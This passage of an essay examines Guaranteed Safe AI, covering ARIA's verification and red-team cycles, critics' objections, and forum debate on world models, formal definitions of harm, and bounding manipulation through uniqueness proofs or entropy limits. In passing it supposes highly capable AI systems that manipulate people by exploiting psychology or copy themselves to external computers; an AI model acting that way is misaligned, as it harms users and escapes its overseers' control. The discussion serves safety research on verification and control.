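ARIA limits the problem by excluding social engineering (tricking people into giving access), badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that the pure-cyber attacks that remain account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would therefore not prevent most of that cost, although ARIA expects them to free defenders to concentrate on the excluded threats.

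ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone either, since a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in use. Its projects run in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. This would be hard to copy for a no-harm specification. Breaking into a test server hurts nobody, but a red team can't look for gaps in a definition of harm by trying to hurt people. It would have to test the definition in the world model, which may have the same gaps.

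### The critics and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that when advocates argue that GS AI is feasible, they talk about closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, yet they argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He concedes that these arguments often come from different people, but calls the approach "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration.

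Defenders of GS AI accept much of this description. They don't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. They also think it is less suited to problems whose outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large population. But they argue that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems, and that securing infrastructure would limit the damage other AI systems can do.

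That is a reasonable case for funding the research, and a working verified firewall would answer the charge of vaporware. But it doesn't show that a general proof of no harm is possible, because proofs about grids and firewalls, however many, wouldn't amount to a proof about an assistant that talks to people. ARIA's choices since 2025 have moved the programme further towards the closed domains that Hatfield-Dodds describes.

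Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Defenders largely agree, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier can check a system's outputs without any understanding of the system itself, just as a person can check a bridge design without knowing how the designer thinks. An assistant's output is text, however, and the verifier would need to predict how that text will affect its reader.

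Andrew Dickson objects that the physical and social world is too complicated to model well enough. The test for viruses is a partial answer for the physical world, since it models a patch of membrane instead of a whole body and errs on the side of caution. Defenders have a much weaker answer for the social world, and they concede a good part of it in their own list of unsuitable problems.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic doubted that caution helps much even with computer code. If an AI system writes programs and some contain hidden security flaws, the sceptic argued, a world model probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as that system to tell the flawed programs from the safe ones. If it can't tell them apart, it has to treat them all as dangerous, and nobody can run any of them.

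A defender replied that the model only needs to predict the variables that matter for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under some assumptions, without modelling its users. The sceptic answered that variables relevant to safety can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else.

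Which of them is right depends on the specification. One of the defender's examples, "The AI never copies itself to an external computer", depends on a fairly small part of the world. The defender also suggested that a detailed model of the human body could show whether a new drug is harmful to swallow. That proof would address a real harm, but only one way of causing it, and a specification against all harm has to cover every way. The defender accepted that ambitious specifications might need a more detailed model.

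### Harm through what people believe

Manipulation is the hardest case for GS AI and also one of the reasons for it. Defenders of GS AI intend it for systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how to write a specification that forbids this. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks where a verifier can prove that an answer is correct and unique.

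A proof of uniqueness leaves the system almost no room to manipulate anyone. Defenders add that when several answers are acceptable, a verifier could instead limit the entropy of the choice, which measures in bits how much information it can carry. A limit of 10 bits allows a choice among 1,024 equally likely answers. An ordinary paragraph of advice carries hundreds of bits, so the limit suits engineering designs better than conversation. It requires no definition of manipulation, because it restricts how much the system can communicate regardless of how the message affects people. There is still no figure for how much useful work would remain, which was the commenter's second question.

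Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the alternative of specifying harmful advice directly. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the user's life, so the world model would need to be very detailed. Developers could instead forbid the chatbot from giving advice that it *believes* is harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, and the proof would not rule out advice that the chatbot wrongly believed was harmless.

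### Is harm easy to detect once it is defined?

In the same forum discussion, the defender granted that defining harm formally and building a world model are both difficult, but thought that once both were done, it might not be very hard to detect whether a given action would cause harm. The sceptic thought this left all the interesting work in those first two steps. The world model has to make available every hidden fact that matters, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault when the camera shows that it is. Given those facts, people could often judge for themselves whether a plan was harmful, and might not need a formal definition at all.

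For a single action in a known context, the defender's claim is largely right, at least for counterfactual harm. A proof about a policy is harder to find because it has to cover every situation in which the policy might be applied. The sceptic's suggestion fails for policies because people can judge one plan at a time, but not the infinitely many cases that a proof covers. AI systems that write proofs strengthen the defender's case by making proofs easier to find, but they don't supply the hidden facts.

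The defender suggested two ways to get those facts. People and language models could build the world model by hand, which might make it interpretable from the start. Or developers could train a black-box model to directly predict the variables that the definition of harm uses. Its inner workings would be obscure, but it would be easy to see whether it predicted harm.

Training a black-box model requires examples labelled with the right answers. Hospitals can supply these for injuries and deaths, but not for counterfactual harm, because it also depends on how each patient would have fared under the default, and nobody has records of that.
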